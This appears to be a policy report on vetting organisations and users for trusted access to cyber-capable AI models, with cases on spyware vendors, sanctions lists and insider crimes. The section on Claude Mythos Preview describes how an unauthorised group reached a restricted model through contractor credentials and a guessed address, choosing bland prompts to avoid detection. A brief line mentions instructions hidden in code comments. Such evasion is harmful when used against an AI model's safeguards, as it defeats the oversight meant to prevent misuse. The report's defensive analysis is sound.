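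In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of breaking the ban. Meta's investigator had found 23 new accounts that showed signs of NSO testing, but Meta withheld some details of how it recognised them. In October the judge refused to hold NSO in contempt because the evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). An AI developer that catches a vendor misusing a model could face the same choice between proving its case and protecting its detection methods. Its contract with the vendor should therefore let it suspend access on evidence it would not want to show in court.

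NSO confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had bought control of the company for "tens of millions of dollars", as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reported in *Spyware maker NSO Group confirms acquisition by US investors*. David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became chairman in November, and the chief executive and one of the founders have since left. NSO wants to get off the Entity List, and Panagiotopoulos suggests that a new American corporate structure could make its listing irrelevant, because the list targets only foreign companies. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

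A company's record still matters after it changes owners, though new owners are a reason to ask fresh questions. In its latest transparency report, NSO promises to respect human rights and control its customers. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* found no concrete evidence in the report for either promise. A reviewer could ask how many customers NSO has cut off for abuse since the sale, and whether its own staff or outside researchers discovered the abuse.

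### Appin and BellTroX

Appin, an Indian company, began by offering technology training. In 2023 Reuters reported that it had grown into a major cyberespionage business that stole secrets from executives, politicians and military officials. Rajat Khare, one of its founders, has denied involvement in hacking for hire.

An Indian court ordered Reuters to take down its article on Appin, and some other publications removed or edited their own coverage after legal threats. Reuters later got the order overturned and republished the article, according to Masnick and Cushing in *entity list*. A reviewer who looked up Appin while the order was in force could easily have missed the most important evidence against it. When an applicant has a history of legal threats, reviewers should also check web archives and court records.

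BellTroX, another Indian company, advertised ethical hacking. In 2020 Citizen Lab linked it to a hacking operation called Dark Basin, whose targets included American nonprofits that campaigned on net neutrality and on what Exxon knew about climate change. Citizen Lab's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026) reports that members of Congress asked the Commerce Department in September to add BellTroX and other Indian companies, including Sunkissed Organic Farms (formerly Appin Technology), to the Entity List. The lawmakers say these groups have targeted more than 1,000 lawyers at major US firms, partly to influence lawsuits.

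Either business could probably have shown a reviewer a valid registration, staff with security training and a client willing to give a reference. But the client doesn't own the targeted systems. A detective who wants the emails of an opponent's lawyer can sign a "penetration testing" contract but can't provide permission from the lawyer's firm. The reviewer should ask for a letter from the owner of the tested systems and confirm it independently. This takes more work than calling the client, but a hack-for-hire firm's client has a strong reason to lie.

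### What government lists catch and miss

Of the two main US lists, the Entity List is narrower. Anyone who wants to send US-controlled goods, software or technology to a company on it needs a licence, which the government will normally refuse, but Masnick and Cushing note that the list doesn't stop American companies from providing services. Using an AI model over the internet may count as a service, so the list may not stop a developer from serving a listed company. Treasury sanctions generally prohibit Americans from dealing with the sanctioned person or company at all.

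Intellexa, a group of companies founded in 2019 by the veteran Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sells the Predator spyware. The US Commerce Department put four of its companies on the Entity List in 2023, and the Treasury sanctioned Dilian and others in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026).

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people it had named. One specialized in setting up offshore companies, and another was the real owner of the company that held the rights to distribute Predator. The Treasury said all three had shown they had distanced themselves from Intellexa, according to TechNadu's *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Executives Previously Linked to the Intellexa Company*. The Treasury didn't publish the evidence. Earlier that month, Google had reported that Intellexa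 was evading restrictions and still selling.

John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, quoted by MeriTalk, asked whether the three had fully stepped away, when they did so, and what they do now. A reviewer should ask the same of any applicant who has come off a list. Good answers should count in the applicant's favour, since removal is pointless if everyone ignores it. A search of the current list won't show who used to be on it, so developers should keep old copies. This is particularly important because the Treasury removed another 84 people and organisations in July 2026, as the law firm Willkie (2026) reported.

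| Applicant | Result of searching the current lists | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | On the Entity List, as of June 2026 | A successor registered in the United States |
| A listed Intellexa company | A match | Sister companies and suppliers under other names |
| A person removed in December 2025 | No match | The earlier sanctions and the reasons for them |
| Sunkissed Organic Farms | No match when lawmakers wrote in September 2026 | Its history as Appin |

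In September 2025 the Commerce Department announced that companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List would automatically face the same restrictions. It suspended the rule within weeks. Developers can apply the same ownership test themselves, whether or not the rule is in force. The list itself may be out of date. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, complained that the Commerce Department had reportedly stopped meaningfully updating it (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration*, 2026).

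Independent research fills some of the gaps. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) traces Intellexa's holding companies and vendors. Later that year, the council published a wider map of the spyware market, covering 435 companies and people in 42 countries, including 95 investors and 20 suppliers. A reviewer could search it for an applicant's directors and shareholders in a few minutes. A match with an investor is only a reason to ask questions, because some investors hold small stakes and have no say in whom a company sells to.

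### Should an AI developer help lawful spyware vendors?

Vendors reasonably argue that police need a way into a suspect's phone because, even with a warrant, they often can't read encrypted messages by going to the phone company. Breaking into one suspect's phone also does less harm than making every manufacturer weaken its encryption. NSO says that its products serve "legitimate and necessary" police and security work.

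The US government allows some use of commercial spyware. The FBI obtained Pegasus in 2019 for limited testing, and the Department of Homeland Security has reactivated a contract with the maker of a similar product. The department says the product poses no significant security risk or risk of improper foreign use. A 2023 executive order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware only if it threatens national security or has enabled human rights abuses.

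Critics reply that vendors lose control after a sale. NSO says that it doesn't know whom its customers target and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuse. If so, NSO can act only after someone has been spied on and has found out. But according to Panagiotopoulos, documents from the WhatsApp case suggest that NSO operated Pegasus itself, in which case it could have known much more.

Spyware vendors' exploits can also end up with other hackers. Access Now's brief cites a report that Google caught Russian hackers reusing exploits from NSO and Intellexa. It also cites *The New York Times* on Israel's decision to block spyware sales to Ukraine and Estonia for fear of Russia's reaction. Governments can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to crime, which weakens the claim that they can depend on these companies.

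Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. The following year, more than 20 governments endorsed a code of practice based on accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. The code is voluntary and addressed to states, so its critics have good reason to doubt that it will restrain vendors. NSO advertised its participation in the process, but French and British officials objected that they had never invited the company and that anyone could respond to the public consultation. Reviewers should therefore give no weight to an applicant's claim to have taken part. A government's endorsement of the code also isn't strong evidence of how its agencies will behave, since democracies such as Poland and Spain have used NSO's Pegasus spyware.

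The argument about warrants has some merit for a police force under real court supervision. But it supports giving access to that police force, under terms written for it, more than to a vendor. A vendor can add customers after approval, and the developer has no reliable way to see what those customers do. For now, developers should refuse spyware vendors and people who supply them with exploits.

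### Rules on unauthorised access

OpenAI's terms for trusted access come close to this position. They forbid unauthorised access, password theft and data extraction, as well as helping sanctioned entities or "identified malicious cyber actors". That last phrase could cover a firm like BellTroX before any government acts against it, although OpenAI doesn't explain who identifies these actors. Customers must report material changes to the information in their application.

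OpenAI's separate terms for government users allow only lawful, authorised defensive work, and prohibit offensive operations and attempts to improve malware. Contractors may use this access only for the approved government work, so a vendor can't get around the ban by applying as a police supplier. The ban is clear and applies even with a warrant, which will frustrate some lawful investigators.

Anthropic requires government red teams and in-house teams to confirm that each test is approved in advance. Its published list of evidence for outside testing firms doesn't include this confirmation. Anthropic should add it, because it matters most for outside firms, which work mainly in other people's systems.

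Government approval of a sale can't replace these rules. American export law still has gaps, and lawmakers quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies* (2026) say that many foreign intelligence agencies can legally hire American consultants and buy advanced US hacking and AI technology.

### An exploit firm with one government client

Pellworth Research is a fictional nine-person company in an EU country. It finds flaws in phones and sells working exploits to that country's national police, its only client. It applies for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit and is honest about its work.

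| Question | A good answer | Pellworth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use the results? | Named organisations that the reviewer can contact | The national police, who confirm the contract |
| Who owns the targets, and have they agreed? | The owners, who have given written permission | Suspects, who have not; a judge approves each use |
| Can the customer resell or share the results? | No, and the firm could find out if it did | The contract forbids it, but Pellworth couldn't find out |
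| Does the sale need an export licence? | The firm has one, or can explain why it needs none | No, because the sale is domestic |
| What have courts, governments and researchers found about the firm, its owners and its former names? | Nothing serious, or proof of what has changed since | Nothing |
| Can the developer check afterwards? | Yes, through records and the customer | No, the police keep operations secret |
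| Do software makers learn about the flaws? | Yes, by an agreed date | Not while the exploits still work |

Pellworth does well on licensing and its record, and nobody has reason to doubt its honesty. But it fails on consent, and good answers elsewhere can't make up for that, so the reviewer should refuse the application.

A promise to let the developer audit the work would not change this decision, and might be worthless. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the California court penalised NSO for defying an order to hand over evidence. A government can also forbid disclosure, so the developer should ask whether the police client could legally stop Pellworth from answering questions.

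Suppose Pellworth instead wants to test phones issued to police officers, with the force's written agreement. The owner has consented, but a working exploit would also work on other people's phones. The developer could approve this project if Pellworth promised to report every flaw to the phone's maker within 90 days and accepted data retention. The developer could then compare the flaws in its records with the reports the makers received. Pellworth would have to keep this work separate from its usual business, which would be hard with nine people, so approval should cover only this project and a few named staff.

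Defense Access could be a compromise, since Pellworth has a network to protect like any other company. But the tier also lets staff validate flaws, which is part of making an exploit. If the developer grants it, only the person who looks after Pellworth's own systems should have it.

The refusal letter should say that the developer refused because of how the exploits are used, and that it found no dishonesty. Pellworth's researchers may later move to ordinary testing firms, where a vague note about a failed security review could count against them.

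## Letting an organisation answer for its own users

When AI developers approve a company, they leave it most of the decision about which employees may use the model. In this arrangement, called delegated vetting, the developer checks the company, known as the sponsor organisation. The sponsor organisation chooses the users, attests to its security controls and accepts responsibility for what its people do.

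One reason to delegate vetting is the number of users. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. If 300 teams had 75 people each, checking all 22,500 users once, at half an hour each, would take 11,250 hours, or about six reviewers working for a year. A large AI company could manage that, but it would find it much harder to keep up with every new hire, transfer and resignation at 300 companies. Anthropic's Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users.

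A better reason is that the employer knows more about its testers than the developer, which sees an account name and a stream of requests. The employer knows where it sends a tester's salary, which client the tester is working for this week and whether the tester resigned yesterday. US employers must also record whether each new employee is a citizen, which is close to what Anthropic needed to know during the nationality order in June.

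Employers can be wrong about all of this, as KnowBe4 was about its North Korean engineer, and a trusted employee can become malicious. Employers also have an incentive to approve users generously, since every extra user makes the subscription more useful and an excluded colleague may complain. Delegation therefore works only as well as the developer's limits and checks on it.

### Seats and named teams

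Under Anthropic's published instructions, only the owner or administrator who applies for the organisation has to submit identity documents. In a full Red Team Access group of 75 users, the other 74 may never show Anthropic an ID.

Anthropic lets a firm add only people "on the team named in your application". But going by the published list, in-house and government teams need to name only their lead, and outside testing firms don't need to describe a team at all. An administrator could add a friend from the network department without contradicting anything on the form.

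The seat limits, 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, are much firmer. Anthropic's developer console counts the seats, and if a firm exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. If each user had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 2.5% with 25 independent users, 7% with 75 and 95% with 3,000. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a cap on each organisation helps but can't keep the total risk low once hundreds of organisations have joined.

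A cap of 75 seats can make access less secure. Every organisation administrator takes up a seat in the console, even one who never tests anything, and a red team of 90 has to leave people out. Some of them will be tempted to borrow a colleague's login, and then nobody can tell who made a request. Anthropic should raise the limit for firms that can show they need it, because giving 90 people their own logins is safer than having them share 75.

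On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a small company can't restrict it to its security staff. A firm with four security engineers and 30 other employees would have to buy a different plan or set up a separate organisation to keep the other 30 out.

OpenAI publishes no seat limit. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator must submit it. Access stays off until a workspace owner turns it on for particular users and groups, or the owner of the company's API organisation turns it on for a project. Daybreak Red also requires single sign-on, in which staff log in through their employer's login system. When someone leaves, the employer can disable one account to block new logins everywhere. Single sign-on also means that OpenAI relies on the employer to confirm who is logging in.

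An organisation's approval can also loosen the safeguards for its less trusted users. OpenAI normally keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for people with Blue access, but a Blue user in an organisation approved for Red can get fewer refusals. The owner who assigns that employee to Blue may not realise this.

Anthropic can confirm some of its requirements from its own systems. For the rest it mostly has the organisation's word.

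| Red Team Access requirement | How Anthropic could know | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 75 users | The console counts them | Signs that several people share a seat |
| API keys turned off | The workspace stays inactive otherwise | Nothing more |
| Users belong to the named team | The firm's word | Staff records and a call to the team's lead |
| Background checks | The firm's attestation | Dated records from whoever ran them |
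| Organisation-controlled devices | The firm's attestation | A device register to compare with logins |
| Outbound network controls | The firm's attestation | A live demonstration on one machine |

Specialized Access adds attested single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. These controls make theft harder, and most established firms will already have them. The background check is the vaguest requirement, because the published rules don't say what it must cover. A firm could search one local court's records and truthfully attest that it had run a check. Anthropic should set a minimum standard for the check, with alternatives for countries where the law limits what employers may ask about convictions.

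### What the sponsor signs

In August 2026, organisations that applied to OpenAI had to accept an addendum to their contract. Giving a false answer, or letting an answer go out of date, counted as a serious breach. Organisations could give access only to staff who needed it, could not share credentials with outsiders, and were responsible for everything anyone did with those credentials. OpenAI also required the person signing to have made diligent enquiries first, so guessing at the answers was itself a breach.

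The addendum required sponsors to tell OpenAI immediately if they suspected misuse. This is probably its most useful duty, since a manager at the sponsor may notice something odd weeks before OpenAI does. But OpenAI could respond by ending the sponsor's access without a refund, which gives the manager a reason to keep quiet. The duty would be more effective if OpenAI promised to treat sponsors more leniently when they report problems promptly.

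A sponsor pays the financial penalty only if a victim discovers that the attacker used an OpenAI model and wins money from OpenAI, and OpenAI traces the use to that sponsor's credentials. The penalty could be large because the usual caps on a customer's liability did not apply, though government bodies that the law forbids to accept such terms were exempt. If a sponsor had to pay $5 million once in every 1,000 serious misuses, the expected cost of each misuse would be $5,000. Losing access is the more believable threat to a testing firm that depends on the model.

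It is unclear whether new customers still accept these terms. The Japanese form, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, still included them in late August. OpenAI has since renamed the application "Request Daybreak Access", and its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, have no section on Daybreak. OpenAI's current Daybreak guidance keeps the bans on resale and third-party access and requires users to accept its Cyber Abuse Policy, but doesn't mention the indemnity or the duty to report suspected misuse. Sponsors that signed in August are probably still bound, because the addendum became part of their contracts. OpenAI should publish the current version on a dated page so that security managers can read it before they apply.

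### Clients of the sponsor

Many security firms work for other companies, so giving them access can involve people the developer has never checked. Anthropic tells organisations that use outside testers to have the testing firm submit its own application. Client work needs a separate approval, which covers one service or product at a time, and Anthropic may remove firms that serve customers without it. OpenAI refers firms that serve clients to its partner programme.

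| Arrangement | Who operates the model | What the customer receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: managed service | The firm's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Anthropic: constrained product | A defensive tool the firm has built | Results, but no raw output and no way to direct the model | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Anthropic: unconstrained product | Possibly the customer, by writing prompts | Possibly raw output | Not yet available |
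| OpenAI: partner programme | The approved partner | The partner's services, or products that include the model | Partners apply to OpenAI |

Anthropic sensibly distinguishes between customers who can write prompts and those who only receive reviewed deliverables. A customer who can write prompts has most of the access an approved user has, without being vetted. When deliverables are reviewed, someone at the firm can ask why a client wants a working exploit for a hospital's login page.

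Constrained products are harder to judge because their limits depend on how well the maker built them. A tool that scans code for flaws has to pass the code to the model, and a customer could hide instructions in the comments. Even if the model ignores them, the customer could upload someone else's software and receive a list of its weaknesses. Anthropic asks what the product does, who uses it and how. Before approving the product, it should also try to get around the product's limits and ask how the maker confirms that customers own what they scan. Ownership checks can make good tools slower to set up, which will annoy honest customers who have old code of uncertain origin.

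OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, NCC Group, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Partners can use Blue or Red in their services and products, but access to the underlying model stays with the partners. Depending on the work, safeguards "can include" identity checks, a defined scope for each test, logging, monitoring and human oversight, though that wording doesn't commit a partner to any of them on a particular job.

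These are well-known companies with a lot to lose, so the risk of a front company is small, but their size creates another risk. Accenture employs several hundred thousand people, and the announcement doesn't specify how many may use the models or who chooses those employees. Limiting access by client project would suit this kind of business better than setting one limit for the whole firm. For each project, the partner could list the client, the staff involved and the systems they may test, then remove their access when the project ends.

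### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company gave it to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day it was announced.

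Most of the details come from one person, whom Bloomberg did not name. The group met in a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models, and used bots to search sites such as GitHub for information that AI companies had left exposed. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, which gave them permission to use some of the company's models and evaluation software. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with AI developers on training.

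The source also said that the group wanted to play with new models and cause no damage. It avoided security prompts and built simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. It supposedly also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model. The only evidence that its intentions were harmless is the word of a person with strong reason to play the matter down. Anthropic could have checked that claim if it had logs of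 the group's requests.

Later coverage added little. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. It also quoted David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use Mythos and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but he offered no evidence. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic appears to have published no findings since.

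The accounts also don't make clear exactly what failed. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials, while The Next Web emphasises the guessed address. An address only gives the model's location, so guessing it should not have been enough to gain access. Either the contractor's account had permission for a model it didn't need, or the vendor's system never checked permissions for each model. If the other members then logged in as the contractor, a second control failed too.

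The vendor was helping Anthropic evaluate models and was not a customer in a trusted access programme, but Anthropic likewise relied on the vendor to control its own people. Identity proofing would not have helped much, since the contractor was presumably a real person with a real job. A list of approved people for each model, which the server checked at every request, would have stopped the guess from working. Tying each session to one of the vendor's computers would have made the session harder to share. Neither measure would stop a contractor from typing in friends' prompts, but the friends could do far less that way.

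### Auditing delegated checks

The website certificate industry has already tried auditing companies that check identities for someone else. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, let partner companies vet some applicants on its behalf. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found improperly issued certificates, including some for example.com that the domain's owner had not authorised. Symantec said the certificates came from a partner that had passed an industry audit.

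Google concluded in March that Symantec had let at least four outside companies trigger the issuing of its certificates and had not supervised them properly. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, while Symantec said only 127 were faulty. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018, and many website owners who had done nothing wrong had to replace theirs.

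A partner's audit certificate seems to have been poor evidence that the partner was doing its job. Ayer found the problem in public logs of individual certificates. Trusted access can't have a public log, because thieves could use a list of approved testers to choose which accounts to steal. The developer therefore has to examine individual users itself, or choose the auditor instead of letting the sponsor do it.

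An audit would naturally start with the user list. Every quarter, certificate authorities must recheck a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates that partners vetted for them. A 3% sample would be far too small for a small team. If three people on a list of 75 should not be there, a sample of three would find at least one of them only 12% of the time, and a sample of 25 would do so 71% of the time. With 75 names, the auditor may as well compare the whole list with the firm's staff records and keep sampling for slower checks. For large Defense Access customers, the auditor would still need to sample the list.

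**Proof of employment** is one of those slower checks. For a dozen users, the auditor could ask for a recent payroll entry with the salary blacked out, then hold a short video call in which the user shows an ID and describes their job. Contractors should show a current contract and name the manager who supervises them. This confirms the link between user and sponsor but adds no evidence that the sponsor is legitimate, since a front company can also put people on a payroll.

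**Removal tests** check whether people who leave the firm lose their access. The auditor picks ten recent leavers from the personnel records and compares each one's last day with the day the firm removed their access. A gap of a few hours is normal, but three weeks means nobody is responsible for removing access. The firm should also disable a test account while the auditor watches, to see whether an open session keeps working. Single sign-on often blocks the next login but doesn't end the current session.

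The hardest requirement is to keep logs tied to named people. OpenAI's enterprise administrators can get records of how their staff use ChatGPT, so many sponsors already have some of these logs. Automated work is harder to trace to a person, because a program that calls the model can prove which system it runs on without showing who started it. The sponsor should record a person and a client for every automated job. An auditor can then choose five busy days from the developer's records and ask who was working, for whom and with what permission.

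The developer may not hold those records if the sponsor is exempt from data retention. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible customers will be able to keep the data in cloud storage they control. Testing firms have good reason to want this because it protects client secrets, but it also means an auditor would be asking the sponsor for evidence against itself. The contract should therefore require the sponsor to keep logs for a fixed period in a form that its own administrators can't alter.

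For an honest firm of 75 users, all four checks might take two or three days a year. That is reasonable for a firm with Red Team Access but too much for a five-person company with Defense Access. The smaller company could instead answer a short questionnaire and face a small chance of a full audit. If an audit finds one former employee still on the list, the developer should remove that user and give the firm a deadline to fix its process. It should suspend the whole firm only if the firm hid the problem or let it happen again, because a sudden suspension would also stop honest testers halfway through a client's job.

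## Security professionals who commit crimes

An audit of a sponsor organisation can confirm that its testers are real employees doing security work. Peter Williams, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino all fit that description, and all four have pleaded guilty to serious crimes committed while they held security jobs. A check of their identities, employers or skills would have found little wrong.

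### Peter Williams and Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes zero-day exploits and sells them to the US government and its allies. These exploits use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An AI developer might refuse Trenchant because of that business, but it would have had no obvious reason to refuse Williams. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). In 2016 he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant.

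Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which follows the court's statement of the offence, reports that in April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker. He signed a separate contract for each tool, with further payments if he kept it working after the sale. The first contract was worth about $240,000, and one in December 2023 was worth $2 million. The contracts for eight tools promised him more than $4 million in total, of which he received about $1.3 million.

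Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the tools onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, then used a personal computer to remove identifying details. He also had "super user" access, which let him see all the network's activity and logs, according to the same newsletter's later account, *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

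In October 2024 Trenchant promoted Williams to general manager. That month the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code, and Trenchant put Williams in charge of the person investigating the leak. The inquiry found no breach of the network, apart from a former employee who had connected a device to the internet when it was supposed to stay offline. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer, whom the company later fired. The developer learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame, but the court documents don't say whether Williams arranged it.

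Williams sold the eighth tool in June 2025, days before an interview with the FBI. When the agents asked how someone could have taken the code, he described the method he had used. On 6 August they showed him his contracts, receipts for his cryptocurrency payments and evidence of the anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

He told the court that he had been suffering from depression, burnout and financial strain. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million during those three years and that he wanted a more luxurious life. Both accounts may be true, but his salary would have reassured most reviewers, who tend to look for poverty. The threat of losing his career, including a job that paid over $775,000 in 2024, did not deter him.

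The harm is hard to measure because Trenchant and the intelligence agencies described it in sealed documents. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, the same amount Williams estimated for just two of the tools. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, Zero Day reported.

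### Incident responders who joined BlackCat

BlackCat, also called ALPHV, was ransomware that stole and encrypted organisations' data so that criminals could demand payment. Its developers left the attacks to outsiders called affiliates and took a share of each ransom. They vetted affiliates first, according to the indictment in *United States of America vs. Ryan Clifford Goldberg and Kevin Tyler Martin* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

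Martino was a ransom negotiator at DigitalMint, a company that bargains with attackers for their victims, and obtained an affiliate account. He shared it with Martin, who also became a negotiator there, and Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia. Between May and November 2023 they attacked five US companies:

| Victim | Ransom demanded | Ransom paid |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device company, Florida | About $10 million | About $1.27 million |
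| Pharmaceutical company, Maryland | Not stated | None |
| Doctor's office, California | About $5 million | None |
| Engineering company, California | About $1 million | None |
| Drone manufacturer, Virginia | About $300,000 | None |

The doctor's practice didn't pay, but its patients were still harmed because the attack led to a leak of their data. After BlackCat's 20% cut, an equal split of the only ransom paid would have given each man about $340,000. Goldberg told the FBI that his share was $200,000 and he had taken part to get out of debt, according to CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat*. Ten days after that interview, in June 2025, he flew to Paris with his wife. Mexican authorities stopped him at Mexico City's airport in September and sent him to the United States.

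CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* describes how Martino also betrayed five DigitalMint clients by telling BlackCat affiliates how much each client was willing to pay and how much its insurance covered, in return for part of the ransoms. The five clients paid $75.3 million in total. In one case he advised an affiliate to keep refusing offers until he found out the client's maximum. A hospitality company that opened with $1 million paid almost $16.5 million, though opening offers are usually low, so the leak may not account for the whole difference.

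Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martino received a 70-month sentence in July, and the government has seized $10 million of his assets.

The dates suggest that not all three were honest professionals who later turned to crime. CyberScoop found in court records that Martino was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. DigitalMint said it ran background checks, but these can't find crimes that nobody has discovered. Martino's earlier jobs, at firms such as the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, would have made him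 look even safer.

### The HackerOne employee

The bounty platform HackerOne dealt with a smaller abuse much faster. On 22 June 2022 a customer complained that someone using the name "rzlr" had sent it a threatening message about a security flaw. The flaw closely resembled one that another researcher had already reported through the platform.

HackerOne's access logs showed that only one employee had opened all the reports that customers suspected of being copied. The employee's job was to sort incoming reports, so opening them was normal. Payment records then linked a bounty to an account that benefited the same employee, who had contacted seven customers and collected a handful of bounties. HackerOne cut off the employee's access the day after the complaint, dismissed the employee within about a week and described the incident publicly on 1 July. The employee had been able to see the reports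 for only 11 weeks.

The logs were useful because investigators knew from the complaint which reports to look up. One person had opened every copied report, which was hard to explain innocently, though opening just one would have meant nothing.

### The cases compared

| Person | Entry checks probably passed | What changed afterwards | What exposed the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Identity, employer, skill and years in government intelligence | Began selling about six years after joining; cited burnout and money | Stolen code in a broker's hands, then payment receipts, contracts and emails |
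| Goldberg | Identity, employer and skill | Debt, by his own account, and an invitation from Martino | Federal investigation, then his own admissions |
| Martin | Identity, employer and skill | No clear change, since he joined DigitalMint after the conspiracy began | Federal investigation |
| Martino | The same, plus DigitalMint's background check | Greater access to victims' secrets; the crimes had already begun | Federal investigation; the case against him included his chats with BlackCat |
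| HackerOne employee | Identity and the company's hiring process | Gained access to customers' reports | A customer's complaint, access logs and payment records |

None of the employers discovered the crime on its own. The FBI alerted Trenchant, a customer alerted HackerOne, and Sygnia and DigitalMint fired the employees involved after hearing from federal authorities, as CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison* reported. In its sentencing announcements, the Justice Department doesn't explain what first led investigators to the BlackCat group.

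AI developers should therefore give outsiders an easy way to report suspected misuse by a trusted-access user. A developer that sees suspicious requests from an approved firm would naturally contact the firm's administrator, but at a company like Trenchant that might have been Williams, so each sponsor organisation should also name a second contact who doesn't report to the administrator.

### What insider research can support

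These cases became famous because they were unusual, so they aren't evidence of how often security professionals commit crimes. The largest research collection of insider incidents belongs to CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, and included more than 3,000 by 2022. It can't be used to calculate a rate either, because it has no count of the honest people who held similar jobs.

Surveys of breaches have the same problem. Verizon's 2024 report attributed about a third of the breaches it examined to insiders, but most of those were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. That figure also doesn't measure what share of insiders cause a breach.

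An early study by CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders (Keeney, Kowalski et al., 2005). It found that 80% of the insiders had worried others at work with their behaviour before the sabotage. This behaviour included lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor performance, which are all common among people who never commit sabotage. About 30% of the insiders had been arrested before, which is close to some estimates for American adults.

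If ten of 10,000 testers were malicious, and worrying behaviour appeared in 80% of them and 10% of the rest, a firm that investigated everyone who showed it would look at 1,007 people to find eight offenders. These rates are invented, but any rare offence with common warning signs gives a similar result. Worrying behaviour is therefore a poor reason to remove someone's access, though it is a good reason for a manager to ask whether they need help.

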